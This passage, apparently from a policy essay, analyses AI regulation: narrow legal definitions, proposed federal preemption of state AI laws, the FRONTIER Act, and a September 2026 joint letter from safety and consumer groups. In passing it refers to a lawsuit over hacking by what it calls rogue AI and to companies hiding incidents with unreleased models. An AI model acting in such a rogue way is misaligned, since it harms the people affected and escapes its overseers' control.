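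So the critics are partly right about definitions. Narrow definitions have spared companies some duties, most clearly in the EU, but broader ones would achieve little without stricter duties. The remedies can also overlap more than the definitions do. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hacking under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which were not written for rogue AI. A California bill on companion chatbots, still under consideration in July, would have required companies to assess risks before release, as frontier developers already do. But the three states' frontier laws do not require the disclosure Gebru and colleagues wanted most, that of training data and model design. The EU's Act comes closer because it requires a public summary of training content.

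### Trading one protection for another

Preemption creates more direct competition, because negotiators have to decide which state laws survive. In 2025 Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed on a version that would have spared some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Under that version, children and musicians would have kept some of their protection, but many other people would have lost theirs. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

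The July version of the FRONTIER Act proposed a different trade. It would have overridden state frontier laws but spared state laws on child safety, so the concession would have come from supporters of state rules on catastrophic risk rather than from supporters of child safety.

These cases show competition, but of a somewhat different kind than critics described in 2023. Child safety laws have usually been protected from preemption, while state frontier laws have been as exposed to it as discrimination laws. People who want rules on catastrophic risk and people who want rules on bias therefore share an interest in opposing broad preemption.

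### The joint letter of September 2026

That common interest appeared in the 16 September letter to the Senate, in which ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for binding federal standards that would leave stronger state laws in place. The signatories included, as expected, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. The organisations complained that companies had both hidden incidents with unreleased models and kept "releasing products that endanger users".

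Their joint demands resemble the agreement that Stix and Maas proposed. Such an agreement would have let the consumer groups keep their own reasons for the demands, but they went further than it required and signed a text that calls AI risks "plausibly existential".

No trade union signed the letter, and neither did AI Now or Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The letter also gives present harms less prominence than its list of signatories might suggest. It lists "additional child chatbot safety requirements" only among further measures that deserve attention, not in the minimum that the groups expect from Congress. A critic could reasonably call this crowding out on a small scale.

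The groups also did not say which harms the federal standards should cover, which is the sort of vagueness that Stix and Maas warned about. If Congress wrote standards only for catastrophic risk, Common Sense Media would have helped win a law that does little for most children who use chatbots. Those children would still depend on the states for protection, so the demand to preserve state laws matters more to child-safety groups than the rest of the letter.
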